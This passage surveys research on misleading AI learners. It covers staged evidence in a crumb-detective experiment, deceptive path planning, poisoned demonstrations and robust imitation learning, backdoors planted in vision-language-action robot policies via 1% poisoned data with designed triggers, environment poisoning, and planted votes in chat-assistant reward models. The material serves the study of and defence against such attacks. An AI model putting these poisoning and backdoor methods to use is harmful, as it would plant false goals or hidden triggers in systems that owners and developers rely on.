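*Leave a trace* (Teo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) models the person who plants evidence and the person who reads it together. Two flatmates have rooms in different parts of a flat, and one takes a snack from the fridge. The snack sheds crumbs somewhere on the way back, and a detective sees only the crumbs and the layout.

The model has two kinds of suspect and two kinds of detective. A *naive suspect* takes the shortest path, and a *naive detective* assumes that suspects do so. A *sophisticated suspect* exploits that assumption by returning along a path where dropped crumbs would point to the other flatmate. A *sophisticated detective* expects this and asks which suspect would have left crumbs there while trying to look innocent. In the household robot's case, the sophisticated suspect is the stager, and the other flatmate is the principal who seems to have left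 the stager's trace.

A suspect $s$ at level $k$ chooses a path $p$ according to its cost,

$$C(s_k, p) = w \cdot \text{len}(p) + (1 - w) \cdot \text{accusation}(s_{k-1})$$

where $\text{len}(p)$ is the path's length, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the accusation term is the probability that a detective one level down would accuse the suspect, rescaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The weight $w$ sets how much the suspect cares about a short walk compared with escaping blame. At $w = 1$ the suspect ignores the detective altogether.

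Suppose the direct path has length 0.2 and a 90% risk of accusation, which rescales to 0.4, while a detour has length 0.4 and a 20% risk, which rescales to −0.3. With $w = 0.7$, the value that best fitted the people in the study, the direct path scores 0.26 and the detour 0.19. Lower scores are better, so the thief should take the detour. If the detour's length were 0.6, it would score 0.33, and the thief would do better to walk straight home. The model chooses using a Boltzmann rule like the one for Alice's choices, so it doesn't always pick the path with the lowest score. With the setting that fitted deceptive participants, it would take the shorter detour about four times as often as the direct path.

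Teo and colleagues modeled a detective by simulating 1,000 paths for each suspect, counting how often crumbs would fall on each square, and applying Bayes' rule. The recursion starts with a detective who ignores the crumbs and suspects both flatmates equally.

### How people planted crumbs and read them

In the first experiment, 100 people drew paths to the fridge and back in nine flats. Half only had to fetch a snack. The other half had to steal a third flatmate's snack without leaving obvious evidence, knowing that crumbs would fall but not where. The second group drew paths an estimated 2.15 squares longer (95% interval 1.36 to 2.95). The difference was in the walk back, when crumbs could fall, and the paths to the fridge were about equally long in both groups.

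The recursive model predicted the direction of this effect but overestimated its size, at 4.50. People may have reasoned less carefully than in the model about where crumbs would incriminate them, or been less willing to draw a roundabout path. Many wandered around the kitchen, perhaps to hide their own trail as much as to frame the other flatmate. Deception took little effort, since a detour required only a few extra clicks.

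The second experiment had 100 detectives. They first drew a few paths as suspects, to understand how the crumbs came about. They then saw 27 scenes with crumbs on the floor and moved a slider between "definitely agent A" and "definitely agent B", with "uncertain" in the middle. Half of them were looking for someone who had fetched a snack. The other half were warned that the person had stolen it and wanted to avoid leaving incriminating evidence. The warned detectives' answers were closer to the middle by an estimated 10.28 points (interval 7.13 to 13.57) on a scale that the paper plots from −50 to 50.

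The recursive model predicts this, because sophisticated suspects leave less informative crumbs. But simpler explanations do as well or better. The researchers compared models by AIC, a score that rises with poor fit and with the number of adjustable parameters, so lower is better.

| Model of the detective | AIC, unwarned | AIC, warned |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive simulation | 206.22 | 203.02 |
| Suspects take random paths | 200.85 | 203.24 |
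| Distances only | 207.16 | 184.87 |

The distance model uses only how far each flatmate is from the fridge and from the crumbs. It fitted the warned detectives' answers much better than the recursive model did, so the experiment doesn't show that they reasoned recursively. They may have looked at who was nearer and then moved the slider towards the middle because someone had told them to expect a trick.

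Distance predicted people's answers poorly in the earlier study of honest crumbs. Lopez-Brau and colleagues had designed the rooms in that study so that the goal nearest the crumbs was not always the right one, whereas a distance rule apparently worked in the later study's flats. Teo and colleagues propose new layouts that would distinguish between the explanations. They also propose larger rewards for correct answers, which might persuade people to think harder.

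### Doubt without a culprit

The second experiment measured how certain the detectives were, but it could not show whether they were right, because there was no actual thief in any scene. The researchers had placed the crumbs to produce a wide range of predicted answers. The warning made people doubt the crumbs, but there is no evidence that it helped them identify who had dropped them.

There is also weak evidence that this doubt had little to do with what deceivers actually do. The researchers tried to predict the warned detectives' answers from the paths that deceptive participants had drawn in the first experiment, and then from the paths of the honest ones. Both sets fit poorly, and the honest paths did only slightly worse (an AIC of 245.34, against 241.10 for the deceptive paths). The evidence is weak because the drawings were too few and too idiosyncratic to cover the kitchens well.

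General advice to reason better may not help people identify the culprit either. Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026) told some people who were assessing a criminal case to focus on the evidence, and others to look for what might prove them wrong. Neither instruction changed how guilty they rated an innocent suspect, but both made them more inclined to gather more evidence or look for facts that would refute their theory.

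A household robot may only need enough doubt to avoid concluding that its owner likes pans on the counter. It can do this without identifying the weekend guest. But a general warning also weakens honest evidence, so the robot learns more slowly and asks the owner more questions.

### Why the next level wins

Modelling deceivers properly, as the sophisticated detective does, isn't a safe way for a robot to avoid this. A simplified version of the flat, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose crumbs fall outside either A's door or B's. A thief who walks straight home leaves them outside their own door 90% of the time, while one who takes a detour to frame the other flatmate does so only 30% of the time.

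The naive detective accuses the flatmate whose door has crumbs outside it. The sophisticated detective expects the thief to have taken a detour to plant the crumbs, and so accuses the other flatmate. If the thief did take a detour, this is correct 70% of the time. But a thief who anticipates this can walk straight home. The crumbs then fall outside the thief's own door 90% of the time, and each time the detective assumes they were planted and accuses the innocent flatmate.

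| Thief | Naive detective is right | Sophisticated detective is right | Detective who ignores crumbs is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, walks straight home | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Sophisticated, takes a detour | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| One level further, walks straight home | 90% | 10% | 50% |

The most sophisticated thief behaves exactly like the naive one and doesn't have to walk any further. The detective could add another level of reasoning and trust the crumbs again, but then a detour would work again. Each detective in this sequence uses a fixed rule to decide from the crumbs whom to accuse, and a thief who knows the rule can choose which crumbs to leave accordingly.

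A more sensible detective would allow for several kinds of thief. If a third of thieves walk straight home and two thirds take the detour, crumbs fall outside the thief's own door exactly half the time, and the detective can learn nothing from them. The detective should then be completely unsure, so the warned participants' doubt need not have been a failure of reasoning. If only one thief in ten takes the detour, a detective who trusts the crumbs is right 84% of the time, but thieves who take the detour still escape blame 70% of the time.

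No thief of any depth can exploit a detective who ignores the crumbs, but this detective is right only half the time. When everyone is honest, ignoring the crumbs lowers the detective's accuracy by 40 percentage points.

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) explains more generally why a reasoner loses to one a level deeper. It defines depth as the number of layers of beliefs about other people's beliefs that a reasoner can represent. A reasoner can only model others who are shallower than itself, so it doesn't consider a deeper opponent's plan as a possible explanation for the opponent's behavior.

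Their main example is a bargaining game of 12 rounds. In each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, and if the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver considers two kinds of sender, one selfish and one that makes offers at random. A selfish sender starts with a very low offer, which the receiver can push up by refusing. Refusing a random sender doesn't raise later offers, so the receiver's best policy is to accept every offer from one.

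A deeper sender knows all this and opens with a fairly generous offer. A selfish sender would rarely do that, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The deeper sender then sharply reduces its offers. A random sender is equally likely to make any of the eleven possible offers, so even a long run of stingy ones never counts against the receiver's conclusion. In the simulations, the sender kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected. The receiver had applied Bayes' rule correctly, but its list of possible explanations left out the true one. A robot has the same problem if its model of a home contains only Alice.

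Alon and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require the receiver to understand the trick. The receiver checks whether the offers match what it would expect from the kind of sender it believes in. A truly random sender would sometimes be generous, so a long run of low offers should look odd even if no single offer does. When the mismatch becomes too large, the receiver stops trusting its conclusion about the sender and switches to a defensive policy, which may mean refusing money it would otherwise take. In simulations, this made outcomes fairer and reduced exploitation.

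A household robot could do something similar by tracking how well its picture of the owner predicts what it sees, and checking with her when the predictions start to fail. A deceiver who knows about this alarm can try to stay just below its threshold, but that limits how much the deceiver can gain. The researchers suggest that an overly sensitive alarm could lead to the kind of unfounded suspicion seen in conspiratorial thinking.

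Repeated encounters help an observer who learns the truth afterwards. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulates an agent that tries to hide its destination from an observer who sees only the first part of each journey. After every journey, the observer learns where the agent was going and updates its model. Methods that had deceived a fixed observer did much worse against this one. An agent that adjusted after each journey also fell behind, because it was always responding to what the observer had already learned.

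The researchers restored the agent's advantage with a method that anticipates the observer's learning. The agent adjusts after each journey and also periodically revises its starting strategy to keep it effective as the observer improves. It needs to see the observer's predictions to do this. A stager could get similar feedback by watching where the robot puts the pans, but the robot seldom learns who moved them unless someone tells it. In that respect, the deceiver has an easier task in the household than in the simulation.

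Real deceivers may not reason many levels ahead, since people in strategic games usually reason only one or two. An assistant could gain a lot from modelling the simplest deceptions, as long as it allows that its list of them may be incomplete.

### Language models as detectives

Teo and colleagues also gave both tasks to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They supplied the pictures and a written list of where the walls, furniture and flatmates were. Only 28% of its answers as a suspect were valid paths, and many of the rest went through walls. Its valid paths did not get longer when the instructions called for deception. As a detective, it gave a usable number in 47% of queries, and those numbers matched people's judgements less well than the recursive model's did. Because more than half its answers were unusable, the result mostly shows how badly GPT-4o handled the tasks and is poor evidence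 about current models.

Models have since become much better at written mysteries. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) adapted a detective board game in which the evidence arrives piece by piece and players answer questions in their own words. Over nine months of 2025, the models rose from the bottom quarter of the human comparison group to about the top 5%. About half of the gain came when models trained to reason at length before answering arrived. These models had an advantage over people early in a case, when there was little evidence, but models in general did worse on longer cases. The evidence was narrative text, so the test doesn't show how well a model would spot a trace that someone had planted in a room.

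*MARPLE* (2024) comes closer to the household robot's question, because the task is to work out which of two agents in a simulated house did something, such as picking up a snack. Models can use sounds as well as sights. If agent A is five steps from the laundry but the recording contains a long run of footsteps, agent B becomes the more likely suspect. This makes staging harder, because the stager has to get the sounds right as well as the crumbs. Teo and colleagues expect suspects to change their behaviour once they know what a detective can hear.

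Nobody seems to have repeated the crumb experiment with a 2026 model. The nearest recent test is in *VeriScene* (2026), where Fu, Zheng and colleagues built a system that uses current models to reconstruct crimes from photographs and witness statements. They generated 25 fictional cases and made 40 of the 65 statements unreliable, for instance by changing a time or contradicting another witness. On 20 test cases, another language model rated the system's agreement with the true course of events at 0.72 out of 1, compared with 0.60 for a model that received all the evidence in a single prompt.

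A model can easily misread a genuine trace. In this case, the photographs showed victims after their rescue, without visible injuries, and the model repeatedly took this as a sign that the suspect was innocent. The researchers corrected the error by explaining in the prompt how the photographs came to be taken.

They also instructed the model that physical evidence overrides testimony. This worked in their cases because they had put falsehoods only in the statements, so the photographs were always accurate. In a kitchen staged to mislead a robot, the same rule would lead the robot to go by the pans on the counter even after the owner had said that she keeps them in the cupboard.

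## Robots that learn goals from corrupted demonstrations

A household robot often has recordings of its owner doing a task, such as cooking. These include each state and action, so the robot only has to infer the goal. A third party can mislead the robot by adding false demonstrations to the collection, or by changing the conditions under which the owner acts while leaving every demonstration genuine. Statistical methods resist false demonstrations fairly well as long as most of the collection is genuine, but they can't detect changed conditions.

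### Teaching a false goal

How many false demonstrations a third party needs depends on how much each one conveys. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an honest version of this problem, in which a teacher wants to convey a reward function to an IRL learner with as few demonstrations as possible. In *machine teaching*, the teacher already knows what the learner should conclude and searches for data that would lead it there.

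The reward is again a weighted sum of features, with weights $w$. Let $\mu^{(s,a)}$ be the feature totals that the teacher can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. If an optimal teacher takes action $a$, then for every alternative $b$

$$w^\top\big(\mu^{(s,a)} - \mu^{(s,b)}\big) \ge 0$$

Each demonstrated choice rules out all the reward weights under which an alternative would have been better. Infinitely many reward functions explain any given behaviour, so the teacher only has to rule out the weights that would make the learner act differently from her, and she doesn't try to single out her own.

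Brown and Niekum's algorithm lists all the constraints that follow from the teacher's complete behaviour and deletes the redundant ones. It then repeatedly adds the demonstration that supplies the most missing constraints. Some demonstrations supply far more than others. In a small grid with one grey square, a path that misses the grey square shows that the teacher doesn't prefer grey, but she may not care about it either way. A path that starts in the top right corner and still avoids the grey square shows that she dislikes it.

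On 20 random maps of 81 squares with eight features, the algorithm chose 17 state-action pairs on average and took about a second. A learner that saw only these pairs acted wrongly in 0.7% of states. An earlier method stopped after five to eight pairs, and the learner acted wrongly in 19% to 31% of states.

A third party could run the same algorithm with a false reward in place of the true one. Brown and Niekum mention that optimal teaching can help in designing poisoning attacks and defences against them, but they tested neither. Their learner also sees only the teacher's demonstrations, whereas a third party's usually have to compete with the owner's.

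The choice of what to demonstrate matters in that competition too, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose an owner can walk to the shop directly, in 10 steps, or past a lake, in 14, and each step reduces her reward by 1. The robot uses the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ to infer whether she values the scenery at 8 or is indifferent to it. If she values the scenery, her total reward is −6 for the lake route and −10 for the direct route, so she walks past the lake with probability 0.982. If she is indifferent, she does so with probability 0.018. One recording of a walk past the lake therefore favours the hypothesis that she values the scenery by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55 to 1.

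Now suppose that the owner is indifferent to scenery, and that all the honest recordings come from a different trip, on which the scenic route takes 20 steps and the direct one takes 10. She always takes the direct route, but someone who valued the scenery at 8 would also take it 88% of the time, so each recording favours indifference by only 1.14 to 1. Given 31 of these recordings and one false recording of a walk past the lake, the robot still considers it slightly more likely that she values the scenery. The *corruption share*, the fraction of the evidence that a third party can replace or add, is only 3% here.

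Human teachers usually pick informative examples, and Brown and Niekum built a learner that assumes they do. It searches for a reward function under which the demonstrations are both optimal and well chosen for teaching it. In a simulated ball-sorting task, it learned faster from informative demonstrations than an ordinary Bayesian learner did. The same assumption would probably help a third party who chose demonstrations to teach a false reward, though the paper doesn't test this.

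### How far one recording can move an average

Many learners don't weigh each choice separately. They average the features over all the demonstrations and look for a policy $\pi$, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, with the same averages:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}[f_i] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f_i] \quad \text{for every feature } i$$

In *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*, Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021) call the average across demonstrations the most successful answer so far to what a learner should match. But a single corrupted demonstration can shift that average a lot. Suppose a cooking robot has 20 recordings in which its owner adds one spoonful of chilli, and someone adds a recording with 190 spoonfuls. The average rises to (20 + 190)/21 = 10, so the robot aims for ten spoonfuls, even though the median is still one.

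Limits on the scores make this much harder. If every score has to lie between 0 and 1 and the honest demonstrations score 0.9, the most damaging false demonstration scores 0. To pull the average down to a target $t$ from an honest score $h$, with false demonstrations that score $f$, the third party needs a share of

$$\varepsilon = \frac{h - t}{h - f}$$

To move the average to a target of 0.5, false recordings must make up 0.4/0.9, or about 44%, of the total, which means adding 16 false recordings to 20 honest ones. A smaller share still moves the average a little, which may be enough if the robot's decision was close.

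Designers can't always set such limits in advance, because they may not know what a normal score is. A robot could use the median of the demonstrations instead, but it isn't obvious what the median would be for a whole policy.

### Learning from the median batch

In *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) consider an adversary who can choose any share $\varepsilon$ below one half of the recorded state-action pairs and change them to anything. The robot doesn't know which pairs were changed.

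Their method extends *behaviour cloning*, in which a robot learns to copy the demonstrator's action in each state. Ordinary cloning chooses the policy that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(s,a)} -\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs. Each term is large when the policy gives the recorded action a low probability. Because the formula averages these terms, a few absurd actions can have as much influence as the 190 spoonfuls.

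An older statistical tool, the *median of means*, limits that influence. It splits the data into batches at random, averages each batch, and takes the median of those averages. False entries affect only the batches they land in, so if most batches are clean, the median stays close to the averages of the clean batches.

Liu and colleagues use this to compare policies. Let $\ell_j(\pi)$ be the average loss of policy $\pi$ on batch $j$. Their algorithm, Robust Behavior Cloning, solves

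$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi} \max_{\pi'} \operatorname*{median}_{j}\big(\ell_j(\pi) - \ell_j(\pi')\big)$$

It looks for the rival $\pi'$ that beats $\pi$ by the most on the median batch, and for the $\pi$ that keeps this margin as small as possible. In practice, it shuffles the data into new batches each round, finds the median batch, and uses it to adjust both policies.

A batch may contain at most $1/(3\varepsilon)$ pairs. There are then at least $3\varepsilon N$ batches, and the $\varepsilon N$ false pairs can spoil no more than a third of them. With 10% corruption, a batch can hold three pairs, and with 20% only one. Above one-third corruption, a batch can't hold even one pair, so the method covers a smaller range of corruption than the definition of the adversary suggests.

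### What the guarantee covers

The theorem assumes that the robot chooses from a finite set of policies $\Pi$ and that the expert's policy $\pi_E$ is in it. With probability at least $1 - c_1\delta$, where $c_1$ is a constant,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\big\lVert \hat\pi(\cdot \mid s) - \pi_E(\cdot \mid s)\big\rVert_{\text{TV}}^2 = O\!\left(\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N} + \tau\right)$$

The left side measures how much the learned action probabilities differ from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. The first term on the right shrinks as the data grows, just as it does when a robot clones clean data. The second term, $\tau$, is the value at which the optimisation ends. Part of it is proportional to the share of the data that is corrupted, and more data doesn't remove that part.

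The paper also bounds how much reward the robot loses compared with the expert. The bound is $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the square root of the expression above, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is closer to 1 when the distant future matters more. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the multiplier is 10,000, although no policy can earn more than 100 times the largest reward for a single step. For long tasks, the bound is therefore uninformative unless $\tau$ is tiny.

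The guarantee is an average over states, so it also allows an attack concentrated on a small share of them. Suppose a pan boils over in 2% of the recorded states. A third party who can alter 2% of the pairs can replace all of the owner's responses to it. The robot could then do entirely the wrong thing whenever a pan boils over, adding only 0.02 to the average squared error.

The researchers tested Robust Behavior Cloning on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". A trained controller served as the expert and supplied 60,000 state-action pairs. The researchers then replaced the actions in up to 20% of the pairs, chosen at random, with either the most extreme values allowed or random ones. Ordinary cloning did drastically worse as the corruption grew, while Robust Behavior Cloning did nearly as well as cloning from clean data. In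 another test, they corrupted 15% of the pairs and varied the size of the dataset from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs. Ordinary cloning still did poorly with more data.

Resistance cost computing time. The researchers measured how many seconds each method took to reach 95% of the expert's performance:

| Simulated body | Ordinary cloning, clean data | Robust Behavior Cloning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 88 | 368 | 4.2 |
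| Cheetah | 174 | 597 | 3.4 |
| Ant | 49 | 134 | 2.7 |
| Walker | 159 | 385 | 2.4 |

Liu and colleagues call these times comparable. A household robot that trains overnight could probably afford the difference.

The experiments don't include an *adaptive attacker*, a third party who knows the defence and designs the false evidence around it. Such an attacker might replace all the owner's responses to one rare event with those of another competent cook, rather than scatter extreme movements over random moments. The theorem applies to this attacker too, but it permits a lot of damage in rare states, as the pan example shows.

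Robust Behavior Cloning also copies what the owner does without inferring a reward. If she buys a different stove, the robot has no goal to help it work out what to change. Someone could run IRL on the recovered behaviour, but the theorem doesn't cover a reward inferred this way.

### Judging whole demonstrations

In a home, a third party is more likely to add complete recordings than to edit single actions in the owner's recordings. Hussein and colleagues had addressed this a year earlier with a method that gives each demonstration a weight between 0 and 1. The weights add up to $M$, the smallest number of demonstrations the user thinks the robot can trust. For any set of weights, the method finds the most random policy that still matches the weighted feature averages. It then looks for the weights that make this policy as predictable as possible. False demonstrations conflict with the honest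 ones, so including them should make the combined behaviour look more random.

On a grid of 25 squares, the method gave all the weight to the two correct demonstrations and none to the false ones. Its policy chose correctly 83% of the time when the false demonstrations were adversarial and 92% when they were random, compared with 100% when there were none. On two standard control tasks, its performance held steady as the researchers added adversarial demonstrations, while ordinary cloning and two other methods got worse. Once the adversarial demonstrations outnumbered the correct ones, all the methods behaved almost randomly.

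Random demonstrations were easier to exclude, and the method could exclude them even when they were in the majority. This suggests that the method might trust a third party over the owner if the third party's false recordings are all alike and the owner cooks a little differently every evening, because the owner's recordings would then add more randomness. The paper doesn't report such a test.

These are also cloning methods. Zheng, Liu and Ni's 2014 paper, *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, is closer to preference inference. Their model uses a hidden variable to weight each data point. According to Hussein and colleagues, it needs an assumption that suits the task, copes with random noise in at most 10% of the data, and can't handle structured adversarial behaviour. They were promoting a rival method, so their assessment isn't neutral, but the last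 point seems plausible for a model of sparse noise.

*Divide and Repair* (2023) defends a learner against an adversary who shows it wrong demonstrations. It splits each demonstration into parts, then repairs or discards individual parts based on their spatial and temporal features. This discards less and could save the untouched part of a tampered recording, which a single weight for the whole demonstration can't do.

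### Poisoned robot policies since 2025

Recent work on poisoned demonstrations seems to concern robot policies, and there seems to be little or no comparable work on IRL. Many current robots run on *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers adapt these models to new tasks with demonstrations, and a third party who supplies some of the demonstrations can plant a *backdoor*. The robot then behaves normally until a certain object or word appears.

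Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, planted backdoors in robots by making 1% of the training demonstrations false. The backdoors were meant to make a robot that saw a trigger object do a different task from the one in its instruction, such as picking up and placing a cup instead of a bowl. Across four models and four sets of simulated tasks, the robots completed the attacker's task 78.2% of the time on average when the trigger was in view. Without the trigger, their success at normal tasks was three to four percentage points below the published figures for unpoisoned models.

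The attack required more than corrupting 1% of the demonstrations. The attackers also designed the trigger object for the particular model and controlled the training, keeping the updates from false and honest demonstrations separate so that the honest ones didn't outweigh the false ones. Two earlier attacks, which used a fixed trigger and ordinary training on the mixed data, succeeded only about 13% and 15% of the time at the same corruption share. Those rates are probably a better guide to what someone could achieve if they could only add recordings to a collection. Someone who publishes a model for others to download could use the stronger method.

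The false demonstrations kept the instruction the same and changed only the behaviour. Whenever the trigger is present, a poisoned robot therefore acts as though the owner's request for the bowl meant the cup. This is close to a false belief about what she wants, but the robot has no separate estimate of her preferences that anyone could inspect and correct.

A median wouldn't necessarily protect the robot. Liu and colleagues' guarantee covers the states that the honest expert visits, so if the trigger object never appears in honest recordings, the guarantee doesn't limit what the robot does when it sees one. A robust algorithm might still fail to learn such a rare pattern, which would help the owner, but the owner can't choose the algorithm if the attacker controls the training.

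Attacks with simpler aims, such as disabling a robot rather than giving it a false goal, need less poisoned data. In *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026), a small number of poisoned recordings taught a robot arm to move to one fixed position whenever a certain word appeared in its instruction. Without that word, it placed Lego bricks as before.

### A path that someone blocked in secret

A third party can defeat all of these filters without adding any recordings. Suppose the owner from the earlier example is indifferent to scenery. Someone blocks the direct path to the shop with a barrier the robot can't see, so she has to walk past the lake every day to get there.

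Because the direct path is blocked, she walks past the lake with probability 1 whatever she wants, so the true likelihood ratio is 1 however many walks the robot sees. But the robot assumes that she could have taken the direct path. It therefore calculates that each walk favours "values the scenery at 8" by 55 to 1, and after ten walks its ratio is $e^{40}$, more than $10^{17}$ to one.

Every recording shows the same route and the owner made all of them, so there are no outliers to discard and the share of corrupted demonstrations is zero. The mean and the median agree, and a method that weights whole demonstrations has no basis for weighting one more than another. Collecting more data only makes the robot more certain of its mistake.

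The barrier doesn't have to be there every day. If it is up on six days out of ten, the robot sees about six walks past the lake and four direct ones. These walks favour a scenery value of 8 over indifference, a value of 0, by a factor of $e^{8}$, or about 3,000 to 1. A robot that can consider any value, not just 0 or 8, would settle on about 4.4.

To resist this, the robot has to be uncertain about what the owner could do. Suppose it allows a 10% chance that a lasting barrier blocked the direct path. One walk past the lake then gives a ratio of

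$$\frac{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.982}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.018} \approx 8.5$$

After ten walks, the ratio is still about 8.5, because a single barrier would explain them all. The drawback is that even when an owner does love the lake and nobody has blocked anything, the robot can never get past 10 to 1 from this trip alone, however often she goes.

The robot can learn more by checking the direct path or by observing her on other trips, since the third party would need a barrier for each one. It has to check the path while she is walking. If the third party removes the barrier in the evening and the robot looks the next morning, the robot finds the path open and becomes more confident that she chose the lake.

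### Wrong beliefs about what was possible

Freedman and colleagues studied this kind of error, in which the robot has a wrong list of the person's options. Here the list contains an extra option, which is the best one for an indifferent owner. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should fall back on safe behaviour when it sees a person do something that isn't on its list, since the list must then be wrong. The barrier doesn't trigger this check, because the lake route was already on the list.

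They also simulated a natural version of the error. A person considered only paths that ended at a goal square, so she overlooked a path that avoided lava altogether and took a long path through lava. The robot assumed that she had considered and rejected the safe path, and its regret was 0.666, compared with a median of zero in the tests with randomly drawn lists.

Some of a robot's errors about which options a person has are harmless on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that the gains and losses cancel out if the person would choose the same thing from either of two lists of options, and chance decides which list she actually has and which one the robot thinks she has. Neither condition holds for the barrier, because it changes what the owner does and the third party decides where to put it.

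A barrier can also count as a change in the dynamics of the owner's surroundings. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that nearly all the standard models of how people choose are sensitive to wrong assumptions about the dynamics. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) adds that changing a single transition can make two reward functions that were equivalent under the original dynamics call for opposite behaviour, with one rewarding a certain action as often as possible and the other as seldom as possible. This is a worst case constructed for the proof, but a third party may deliberately look for such cases.

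*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) considers a learner that, like the robot, knows the dynamics of its own environment but not those the expert faced. The learner tries to match how often the expert visited each state. No third party chooses how the two environments' dynamics differ.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more reassuring result for small errors. It covers a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the goal, or who is either more consistent or less consistent than the learner assumes. Apart from the usual error from limited data, the learned reward works about as well in new settings as the demonstrator's own behaviour. This result holds only if some reward close to the true one would explain the behaviour. The owner's walks past the lake don't meet that condition, because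 explaining them without the barrier would require the scenery to be worth well over 4, and the owner gives it no value.

### Changing the world around a learner

*Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic, Devidze and co-authors, 2020) studies an attacker who can change both the rewards and the dynamics of a learner's environment during training. The attacker looks for small changes that would make the learner adopt a policy of the attacker's choice, and under mild conditions can easily force any policy. The original version of the work, *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), describes such attacks as mathematically equivalent to machine teaching with an adversary as the teacher.

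The attacks in these studies target reinforcement learners, which try to maximise a reward signal they receive. The robot on the way to the shop is trying to find out what someone else wants, so the results don't transfer directly to preference inference. But the robot's owner is in a position much like the learner's, since she does the best she can in surroundings that someone has altered. If the attacker can force her to behave a certain way and the robot doesn't know about the change, the robot will infer a preference she doesn't have.

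The owner's attacker has less power than the one in Rakhsha and colleagues' work, because a barrier changes the dynamics but not what the owner enjoys. Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that attacks on the dynamics alone aren't always possible. They studied an attacker with even less control, who can't change the environment and can only act alongside the learner. This attacker tries to depart as little as possible from its usual behaviour.

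One of their examples can be adapted to a shared flat. Suppose the owner gets a reward of 1 for eating at the same time as her housemate, 0 for eating at home at a different time, and 0.6 for eating out. The housemate usually eats early, so the owner does too. If the housemate starts tossing a coin to choose between early and late, eating at home is worth only 0.5 on average, so the owner eats out. A robot that doesn't take the housemate into account would conclude that she prefers restaurants to eating in company.

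If eating out were worth only 0.4 to her, the housemate couldn't bring this about with any choice of mealtimes, because she could always get at least 0.5 by picking the time the housemate picks more often. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether such an attack is possible is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. An attacker may still find a good plan by trial and error. The researchers' search algorithms found attacks in several test environments that required only small changes to the attacker's usual behavior.

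*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for whether an attacker who alters only the reward signal can steer a learner with little tampering. The test applies to environments in which rewards and dynamics depend linearly on a set of features. The attacker leaves the reward for the behaviour it wants alone and changes the rewards for everything else, so it tampers only when the learner strays from that behaviour. The test computes the largest margin by which the attacker can make that behaviour look best. If the margin is positive, the learner strays less and less often, and the average amount of tampering per round of training shrinks towards zero. Otherwise, the attacker has to keep tampering at a steady rate, even against a learner with no special defences.

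Some environments thus resist attacks that use little corruption, because of how their features link the rewards of different actions. A similar test for preference inference would be useful for finding which false preferences a third party could convey with little corruption in a given home.

A defence can also exploit an attacker's tendency to change no more than it needs to. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker changes the rewards as little as possible while making its preferred policy best by a fixed margin. Such an attacker makes a competing action look worse only until it loses by exactly that margin, so the learner can treat actions that lose by exactly the margin as suspicious and the others as untouched. The learner then works out which true rewards could have led to the rewards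 it sees, and picks the policy with the best worst-case performance across those possibilities. That policy does at least as well under the true rewards as it appears to do under the poisoned ones.

The guarantee depends on the attacker changing the rewards no more than necessary. An attacker who changes them slightly more can leave rewards that don't fit the pattern, and the learner will then reconstruct the wrong set of possible original rewards. Even against an attacker who makes only the minimum change, in some environments the defence's worst-case performance is lower than that of the policy the attacker wanted.

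A robot could reason in a similar way about the owner who always walks past the lake, by working out the least interference that could explain her route. If one barrier would explain every trip, it is probably worth checking the direct path while she is out. She probably likes the lake if the explanation would require a dozen barriers on a dozen different trips.

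## Reward models trained on planted comparisons

To learn what people want, the developers of a chat assistant show them two answers to the same request and ask which is better. The principal is the whole group of people whose judgements the assistant should learn, and a third party misleads the assistant by supplying false judgements in their name. For example, a drinks company could pose as ordinary users and mark every answer that praises its product as the better one. Because these judgements can resemble honest ones, a filter that removes them will probably remove honest ones too.

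A *reward model* gives a score $r(x, y)$ to an answer $y$ to a request $x$. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

This is the Boltzmann model with two options and $\beta = 1$. Fitting it means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If 90 out of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, the best fit gives A a score about 2.2 higher than B's. A third party would have to add 81 votes for B to reverse the order. But if nobody else has compared A with B, or anything like them, a single false vote decides which scores higher.

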